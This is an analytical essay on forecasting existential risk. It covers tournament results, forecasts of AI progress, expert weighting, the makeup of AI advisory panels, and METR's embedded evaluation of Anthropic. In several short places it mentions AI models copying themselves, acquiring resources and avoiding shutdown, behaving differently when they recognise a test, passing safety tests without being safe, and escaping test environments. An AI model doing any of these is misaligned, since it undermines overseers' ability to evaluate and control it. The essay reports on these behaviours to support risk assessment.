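The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that specialists and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the specialists' estimate of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war, so the disagreement about AI was not unusual as a ratio. The ratio was largest for pathogens, at more than 80.

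The estimate for pathogens is also the least reliable. To avoid giving anyone dangerous ideas, the organisers kept pandemics that might cause a catastrophe or extinction out of the discussions and asked about them only in surveys before and after the tournament. Of the 14 specialists in biological risk, eight were graduate students and only one worked in synthetic biology. Seven of the 14 answered the second survey, and their median is the 1.01% in the table. The forum post of August 2026 on what biologists think gave these specialists' estimate for a catastrophic engineered pandemic as 0.8%, which is oddly lower than their estimate for extinction. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results, lists 0.8% as the superforecasters' estimate, so the post probably attributed it to the wrong group.

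Which group one trusts affects policy. Clancy, who then worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, used the tournament to ask whether faster scientific progress is worth the risk of deadlier engineered viruses. Using the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk, the benefits to health and income usually outweighed the danger. Using the specialists' estimates, the benefits could fall short if one counted the welfare of people living more than about a century from now. Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters' estimates.

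### Why neither side persuaded the other

The organisers had hoped that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgement would produce a shared estimate. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, it reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the next few years. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

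The tournament's format probably made matters worse. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers spread the debate over 59 questions when it should have focused on a few, such as how suddenly AI would surpass people. He also noticed no one with substantial machine-learning expertise, although he met only a small fraction of the participants. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, which quotes him, calls this the best reason to discount the result. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may not have been typical.

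The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive debate. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls, and by the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of the worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to politicians' new interest in AI after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

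Misunderstanding therefore explains little of the gap, and Rosenberg and colleagues think that general outlook explains more. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from the observation that humans, a more intelligent species, wiped out large mammals on most continents when they arrived. In the larger tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens. Knowledge of neural networks alone would not explain that pattern, so outlook seems to have mattered there too.

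The numbers may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. In a separate survey of the public, people asked for the chance of extinction as odds (1 in some number) gave answers about a million times lower than people asked for a percentage. A researcher at the institute thought the format would sway superforecasters and specialists less, because they are used to probabilities or had already formed an opinion. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the eightfold gap between 3% and 0.38%.

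### How the first 38 questions turned out

By the middle of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 forecasts from an existential risk tournament, covering AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The tournament's best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at about the third percentile of the tournament's participants.

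Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI systems achieved.

| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
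| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists were wrong, but less wrong. One way to measure the difference is to divide their probability by the superforecasters' for each result and multiply the four ratios:

(21.4 ÷ 9.3) × (25 ÷ 7.2) × (43.5 ÷ 20.1) × (8.6 ÷ 2.3) ≈ 65

The same advances in language models produced all four results, so the results were not independent. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, they favour the specialists' view of AI progress by roughly 3 to 1, rather than the 65 or so to 1 that four independent results would give.

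On green technology, however, the superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, but it happened only in AI. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about how fast technology moves, as well as knowledge of language models.

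Neither group of individuals beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours these methods. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's. There was weak evidence that the median beat predicting no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

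### The virology test that AI had already passed

Also in 2025, the institute published a study that combined a forecast about AI with a forecast about harm. It surveyed a group of superforecasters and 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity. The specialists were the 3% of those approached who completed the long survey. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people was 0.3% per year. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% per year if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving practical laboratory problems.

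If the yearly risk stays constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade is:

At 0.3% per year: 1 − 0.997¹⁰ ≈ 3%

At 1.5% per year: 1 − 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 14%

Most participants had not expected AI to do this well on the test before 2030, but the researchers found that an existing model had already done so. Taken literally, the specialists' answers therefore implied a risk five times as high as their estimate for the present.

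There are reasons not to take the 1.5% literally. People who imagined the test result arriving in the 2030s may also have imagined cheaper laboratory equipment or better commercial services by then, which would raise the risk too. Answering questions about laboratory problems is also easier than growing a virus. The lack of such an epidemic since then doesn't show that the estimate was too high, because at 1.5% per year, two years would pass without one about 97% of the time. The researchers could check only the timing of the capability, which the specialists had expected years too late even though the test was in their own subject.

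### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

Forecasters have since predicted the speed of AI progress several more times. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, another Forecasting Research Institute project, repeatedly asks specialists, superforecasters and members of the public about AI over the coming years. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared some of the panel's forecasts, and others made elsewhere, with 18 months of progress.

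Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what those leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
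| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: by the end of 2026, AI completes 80% of software tasks that take a person three hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Most forecasters: AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |

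Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel about FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, so the typical forecast was even further off. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI proved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

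Todd attributes some of the errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a test on which models score low may soon become easy.

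The comparison is imperfect evidence of how well each group forecasts. Todd, who chose which forecasts to discuss, has long argued that advanced AI may arrive soon. Company leaders usually make loose public statements without probabilities, so a critic could score the same statement as right or wrong. Still, their better timing is what one would expect from people who see unreleased models and decide how much computing power to buy.

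Other forecasters did well over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey of forecasts for benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, forecasters predicted 60% and AI reached 72.6%. They missed badly only on Cybench, a hacking test, where they were 20 percentage points too low. Forecasters can sometimes predict AI benchmark scores well some months ahead, then, and their accuracy may depend as much on the date and choice of questions as on their profession.

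### Why near-term accuracy says little about extinction

It may seem that the world could settle the tournament's main disagreement by waiting until 2100. If AI has not caused extinction by then, the superforecasters' 0.38% will look better than the specialists' 3%. But both groups thought survival very likely:

P(no extinction, if the risk was 0.38%) ÷ P(no extinction, if the risk was 3%) = 0.9962 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 1.03

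Someone who began by giving the two estimates equal credit should end the century giving the lower one 50.7%. To favour it by 20 to 1, one would need more than 110 independent centuries without extinction. The same calculation for other questions in the tournament gives:

| Question about AI | Specialists | Superforecasters | Support for superforecasters if it does not happen | Support for specialists if it does |
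|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 1.0002 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 1.03 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 1.11 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 |

The evidence in the last column is much stronger, but after an extinction hardly anyone would be left to use it.

The usual substitute for measuring accuracy on long-term questions is to measure it on questions that resolve sooner. If the most accurate forecasters of the next few years also agreed about 2100, their view would deserve extra weight. After scoring the tournament's 38 questions, the institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. This is a weak test, because the participants' accuracy varied little and many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. But the results so far don't support claims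 that good forecasters are either worried or calm.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' answers, seemed at first to favour the lower estimates, but it may not show who knows more about the risk. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.088% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI specialists, only five people, gave 0.24%. Hadshar points out that superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may have scored well because they know each other's views.

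Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring the worried group and the sceptics closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers' typical pair of participants began 22.7 percentage points apart. Learning the answer would have left them 21.5 points apart on average, a reduction of about 5%.

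People can take a piece of evidence seriously and still expect to learn little from it. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, would raise it to 1% if a model passed such a test, and thinks there is a 1% chance of a model passing. A pass would multiply the sceptic's estimate by ten, but the sceptic is 99% sure that the estimate will hardly move. Both sides had already built their expectations about the next few years into their estimates, and those expectations were fairly similar.

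*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had warned before the tournament that forecasting contests are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term stand-ins for distant outcomes are hard to find. AI forecasting programs now face the same difficulty. A program can answer thousands of questions about elections and prices, far more than any person, without building a record on extinction. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best programs that summer by a margin that chance could easily explain. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) argues that researchers now need to find out how fast the programs' skill declines on less ordinary questions.

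### Forecasting capabilities and forecasting harm

Superforecasters underestimated AI, so one might conclude that their estimate of extinction is too low as well. The conclusion is partly right, and the tournament's closing survey gives an idea of how far it goes. It asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as cheap AI able to replace human labour completely, had arrived by 2070. It also asked about transformative AI, which it defined as AI that makes the world economy at least 15% larger in one year than it had ever been. These are the median estimates of extinction by 2100 among the people who answered:

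| Assumption | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.225% |
| AGI by 2070 | 6% | 1% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 1% |

Someone who thinks the superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress can correct for this by using the estimate they gave on the assumption that AGI is developed. That estimate is 1%, more than four times their original figure but only a sixth of what the specialists gave on the same assumption. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what a very capable AI system would do and how people would respond. The correction may be too small if AGI comes soon, because the assumption covers arrival in both 2030 and 2069, and an early date leaves less time to prepare.

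The sceptics and the worried group gave similar chances, 90% and 88%, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100. They disagreed about how often such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, how well society would respond, and when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date for that shift was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a collapse in human wellbeing, at 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%.

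Forecasting how people and institutions will respond to a capable AI system is a different task from forecasting its test scores. By October 2026 AI had far exceeded most predictions on mathematics and programming tests, but Todd notes that most forecasters had rightly expected little effect so far on employment and economic output. Hinton's forecast about radiologists went wrong largely because of this difference. Even someone who predicts every test score correctly may expect the consequences too soon.

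Economic effects usually depend on the cooperation of employers, customers and regulators. A single attacker with an engineered virus does not need it, so slow adoption in offices offers little reassurance about misuse. Forecasts of harm are best judged by the record of earlier forecasts of harm, and there is almost no such record for catastrophes.

Natural pandemics come closest, because forecasters can at least start from history. Most of the tournament's teams used a yearly chance of 0.3% to 0.35% that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. Over the 78 years to 2100 this gives:

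1 − 0.997⁷⁸ ≈ 21%

1 − 0.9965⁷⁸ ≈ 24%

Both groups then lowered the result because medicine has improved, the specialists to 8.14% and the superforecasters to 3.62%. These estimates differ by a factor of about two, much less than the groups' estimates of extinction from AI. Astral Codex Ten observed that the two groups generally gave similar answers where there was clear past data and different answers about things that had never happened.

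Even so, Williams found that the specialists expected more deaths overall from engineered pathogens than the superforecasters did, although the two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular routes, such as laboratory leaks and attacks with biological weapons. The specialists may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself, or one of the groups may not have connected its overall estimate to the events that would cause the deaths.

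The tournament's next large set of questions will have answers in 2030. The specialists gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he has, the result will favour the specialists by 9 to 1. Both groups forecast that about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths will have occurred by then.

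## Choosing a panel, weighting its members and deciding what risk to accept

Everyone on a panel might agree that AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century and still disagree about whether companies should keep developing it. One member might accept that chance for the sake of faster medical research. Another might think that nobody is entitled to impose it on people without their consent. More data about AI would not settle their disagreement. People need to know how a harm could happen to estimate the risk, but deciding whether to accept it also requires weighing the benefits and considering who would suffer.

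Cardiff University's *Following the science* (2020), a blog post written during the first COVID-19 lockdowns, uses a doctor's advice to explain the difference between believing an expert's factual claims and following an expert's recommendations. A patient has good reason to believe an honest and well-informed doctor who says that 20% of people whose hearts stop outside hospital are successfully resuscitated. But if the same doctor advises the patient to sign an instruction refusing resuscitation, the patient also needs to know that the doctor weighs a longer life against a dignified death roughly as the patient does.

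Advice from a whole profession can mix facts and values in the same way. *What do experts know* points out that epidemiologists who recommended lockdowns were judging effects outside their field, such as depression among people who lived alone, and weighing them against infections. Even if every epidemiologist had recommended a lockdown, their agreement would not have been expert knowledge that it was the best policy.

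Estimates and values are hard to separate completely. An economist estimating how many people a recession caused by lockdown would kill has to assume something about who will have access to healthcare, and the Cardiff University post points out that this is partly a political decision. A panel can still separate estimates from value judgments well enough to be useful if it says which policies it assumed in its estimates.

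### Questions that science cannot answer

Some questions about risk look purely technical, but science cannot answer them. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, called such questions "trans-scientific" in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). His main example was the effect of very low doses of radiation. An experiment to find out whether a dose of 150 millirem raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent would require about 8 billion mice.

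Weinberg's other examples included the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Suppose that each reactor has a probability p of such an accident in a year. The chance of seeing no accident in n reactor-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below some limit, engineers need enough accident-free years to bring this down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 ÷ p

For a limit of one in a million, that is about 3 million reactor-years. The world's 400 or so power reactors would have to run for about 7,500 years without a catastrophe.

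Weinberg thought that scientists had a duty to tell the public where science ends, and that other people had a right to join the debate beyond that point. Questions beyond it, which he called trans-scientific, can still have better and worse answers. Engineers can test a reactor's pumps and valves thousands of times and work out which combinations of failures would release radiation, although they may miss one. The chance of an AI catastrophe is trans-scientific because nobody can rerun the century 1,000 times to see how often one happens, but people can test some of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe.

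### How much evidence is enough

When evidence is incomplete, people can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. According to the argument from inductive risk, the evidence a scientist should require depends on how bad each error would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic version in 1953. He argued that a scientist should demand much stronger evidence to conclude that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than to conclude that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

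If p is the probability of the danger, a precaution is worth taking when p times the cost of missing the danger exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. This gives a threshold:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

A hospital that considers missing a heart attack 99 times as bad as admitting a healthy patient should admit anyone whose chance of having one is above 1%. A jury that considers convicting an innocent person ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one should convict only if it is more than about 91% sure. The hospital needs much less evidence to act than the jury does, even if both are equally good at weighing it.

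The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let someone else apply the threshold. This is good advice for a panel on catastrophic risk, but it does not remove values altogether, because experts make many small judgements before they reach a number. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, used the example of dioxin, a toxic by-product of paper-making and other industries. In a 1978 study, researchers fed it to rats and examined slides of their livers. Other pathologists re-examined the slides in 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. The 1990 group, whose work the paper industry paid for, counted the fewest. A pathologist who is unsure about a slide must still put it in one category or another, and the choice changes the estimated risk to people.

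Warnings about AI are a harder case, because missing a real danger could do enormous harm. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was responding to a *Nature* editorial that called warnings of extinction "fearmongering narratives". He argued that the journal's editors could not have had enough expertise to dismiss the warnings with the confidence that such a grave danger requires, when leading researchers such as Stuart Russell at Berkeley took them seriously, though he did not claim that the warnings were correct.

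Price therefore thinks the burden of proof is uneven. Anyone who wants the world to set the danger aside has to show that it is extremely unlikely, while those who want it investigated only have to show that it is not extremely unlikely. The same standards apply to experts in AI.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, the rate is roughly one accident in every 10 million flights, which he treats as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight, so the comparison doesn't settle what the limit should apply to. If it applies to each year, it allows a risk of about 1 in 100,000 over a century. If it applies to each new model, and companies release 100 a year, the allowed risk over a century rises to about 1 in 1,000.

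Price's argument is also stronger as a case for investigating AI than for stopping it. Research on a danger costs little, so even a small probability can justify it. Halting a technology might delay medicines that would save many lives, so a false alarm would also do harm. Severity is not enough by itself, and a panel also needs some plausible way for the disaster to happen, as with Ord and colleagues' example of the dropped pencil.

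### Why values cannot replace estimates

People's values can't tell them how likely a disaster is. A town may decide that a one-in-a-million risk from a laboratory is acceptable, but that decision doesn't affect how large the risk is. People who dread engineered viruses may reasonably want stricter limits than officials do, but their dread is not evidence that such viruses are easy to make.

South Africa's experience with AIDS shows the danger of letting a politician choose panel members for their opinions. In 2000 President Thabo Mbeki, who doubted that HIV causes AIDS, convened an advisory panel on which about half the members rejected a scientific consensus reached years earlier. His government delayed providing antiretroviral drugs, and researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths. South Africans were entitled to decide politically how much to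 spend on treatment, but not whether HIV causes AIDS.

Relevant technical knowledge does not always belong to people with scientific credentials, as the sociologist Brian Wynne found when he interviewed sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, heavy rain carried radioactive caesium onto the Cumbrian hills. In June the government banned farmers there from moving or slaughtering their sheep, and told them to expect the ban to last about three weeks. Scientists expected the caesium to bind quickly to the soil, where grass could not absorb it. They had based this on clay soils, but the hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays available to plants. Some farms were still under restrictions in 2012.

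The farmers knew things about sheep and land that the scientists did not. Officials advised them to keep lambs in the valleys, which were less contaminated, but the farmers knew that the valley grass would run out, which would harm later breeding. In one experiment, scientists spread a clay mineral on the ground to absorb caesium and fenced sheep onto the treated plots. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the hills would lose condition in pens, which would spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for that reason.

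The farmers could not have detected the caesium without the scientists' instruments. Many farmers suspected that some of it came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear plant that had a serious fire in 1957. Officials at first blamed Chernobyl alone, but laboratory work later showed that the farmers were partly right. Scientists attributed about half of the caesium to older sources, including the 1957 fire and nuclear weapons tests.

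Collins and Evans described these farmers as experts without certificates because they had contributory expertise in hill farming. On this reading, Wynne's study shows that a panel should include people who run the systems a disaster would spread through, not that any member of the public could have improved the predictions. For an AI catastrophe, these people might include engineers who keep a power grid running and nurses who would be the first to see a strange disease.

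### Cooke's method of weighting experts

Once a panel has been chosen, someone has to combine its members' estimates. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining expert judgements where data are lacking. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed one of the best-known versions. Analysts have since used his method to assess reactor accidents, a volcano on Montserrat and the melting of ice sheets.

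In Cooke's method, experts answer test questions from their own field as well as the questions the panel was set up to answer. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each quantity, the experts give a low, a middle and a high value, which they should think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bands. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the two middle bands and 5% in the highest.

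The table shows two imaginary experts who each answered ten test questions. One is cautious and the other is overconfident.

| | Below the low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected for ten questions | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Cautious expert | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | about 0.55 |
| Overconfident expert | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | about 0.014 |

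The calibration score comes from a measure of how far the observed shares, s, are from the expected shares, p, added up over the four bands:

D = sum of s × ln(s ÷ p)

If a perfectly calibrated expert answers N questions, 2 × N × D approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability of a value at least as large as the one observed, which is the chance that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly through bad luck. The overconfident expert's ranges should have contained about nine of the ten true answers but contained only five.

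Calibration alone would reward people who gave enormous ranges, so Cooke multiplies it by a score for informativeness, which is higher when the ranges are narrower. Suppose, after rounding, that the cautious expert has a calibration score of 0.5 and an informativeness score of 1.0, while the overconfident expert has 0.01 and 2.0:

Cautious expert: 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5

Overconfident expert: 0.01 × 2.0 = 0.02

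The two products add up to 0.52, so the cautious expert gets 0.5 ÷ 0.52, or about 96% of the weight, and the overconfident expert gets about 4%. If the cautious expert puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and the overconfident one puts it at 20%, the weighted estimate is about 1.7%, compared with 10.5% if they count equally. Analysts often exclude anyone whose calibration score is below a minimum such as 0.05, which would leave the overconfident expert with no influence.

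Weights can look good because the analyst tests them on the same questions used to set them. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke checked for this using 33 studies from the previous decade. They set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If neither method were better, a result that good would happen about one time in 1,000. An earlier, smaller test by the decision analyst Robert Clemen found no clear advantage.

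Colson and Cooke scored forecasts by multiplying calibration by informativeness, which is also how the weights are calculated. On the questions held back, forecasts with Cooke's weights were about twice as informative as those with equal weights, but their calibration scores were only about three quarters as high. Their higher combined score therefore came from narrower ranges. Narrower ranges may suit an engineer who needs a usable estimate, but someone who mainly fears that a catastrophe will fall outside the range might reasonably prefer equal weights.

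### Finding test questions for AI catastrophe

Cooke's method works only if skill on the test questions carries over to the questions that matter. A volcanologist can answer test questions about past eruptions and then forecast the next one. An AI researcher can be tested on benchmark scores, but in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to people's estimates of extinction risk. If one researcher received 96% of the weight for answers about benchmarks, the panel's estimate of extinction risk would in effect be that person's opinion, with no evidence that the person was good at judging that risk.

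The available answers may also be unreliable. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might undermine human control. Companies report how their models score on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to behave well or only to pass the tests, so an expert who correctly predicts a score may not have predicted anything about safety.

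Better test questions exist for single links in the causal chain. Analysts could ask panel members how many of 100 beginners completed a harmless laboratory task with an AI model's help, or how long a company's monitoring system took to detect that an agent had left its test environment. They could use unpublished results so that nobody could look up the answers. The panel could then weight virologists by their answers about laboratory work and security engineers by their answers about escaped agents. No comparable question exists for the last links, such as whether people would regain control of an AI system that had already caused great harm. For those, a panel can show the full spread of its members' estimates without claiming to know who deserves more weight.

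### How three AI panels define a qualified member

The three best-known official panels on AI choose their members mostly by credentials, nominations and rules about balance or independence, and none selects them by testing their calibration.

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how people might manage them. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. About 30 governments, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, name representatives to an advisory panel. These representatives and outside reviewers can comment on drafts, but the chair and the writers control the text. The senior advisers to the first full edition, published in January 2025, included Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to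 answer the AI Impacts survey. The report therefore drew on people who disagreed about how to study AI risk, but this depended more on the organisers' good choices than on a formal rule.

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Anyone could apply. The Secretary-General recommended a list, and the Assembly appointed the members. The selection criteria are outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and sexes. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel may not consider military uses of AI, so a specialist in nuclear command could contribute little on the subject they know best.

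The scientific panel required by the EU's AI Act has up to 60 members, chosen by the European Commission. They need scientific or technical expertise in AI and must be independent of every company that provides AI systems or models. In its call for applicants, the Commission asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience. Unlike the other two bodies, this panel can trigger official action by sending the Commission's AI Office a formal alert if its members suspect that a general-purpose model poses a specific risk across the EU.

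| Panel | Who chooses members | Main qualification | Ties to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and organisers choose writers; governments name advisers | Expertise in AI or its effects | Companies may comment on drafts but do not control the text |
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation | Expertise in AI and related fields, with limits by country and employer | Members must disclose conflicts of interest |
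| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Scientific or technical expertise in AI | Members must be independent of AI providers |

The UN's rules do most to stop a few countries from dominating, while the EU's do most to keep companies out. Neither set of rules guarantees that someone on the panel understands epidemics. By contrast, the charter of the American biosecurity board lists about twenty fields that its members might come from. A panel of excellent computer scientists from 40 countries could still have the weakness that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in SAGE, whose leaders had no systematic way of checking which fields were missing. Governments could reduce that danger by listing the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, then making sure someone on the panel knows about each one.

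Excluding AI company employees from a panel protects it from their interests but also leaves it without people who have seen unreleased models. In the autumn of 2026, two companies tried to narrow this gap by letting outside evaluators work in their offices.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until then, outside evaluators had often received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Safety also depends on whether the company monitors every use of the model, which nobody can learn by questioning the model. Apollo, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, adds that models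 may behave differently when they recognise a test.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given a team from METR "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should have expertise in testing advanced models and not hold shares in the company they evaluate. The Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (IT之家, 2026) says that Anthropic does not pay METR for this work and that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees.

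METR published the first large result in November, from work begun in August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that over eleven weeks METR's team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. An outsider could have tracked the scores of released models, but could not have questioned staff or seen how much of the research AI was doing.

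The access also let METR disagree with the company on specific points. Anthropic had published a report on the danger of AI speeding up AI research beyond people's control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of that report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

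Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions about risk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help other developers move faster. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the October terms allow redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model structure. For the November assessment, however, METR describes a right to redact any non-public information.

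The amount of redaction is a poor measure of a company's openness. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block publication or remove anything it liked. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report. The team with deeper access learned more confidential information, so Anthropic had more to remove.

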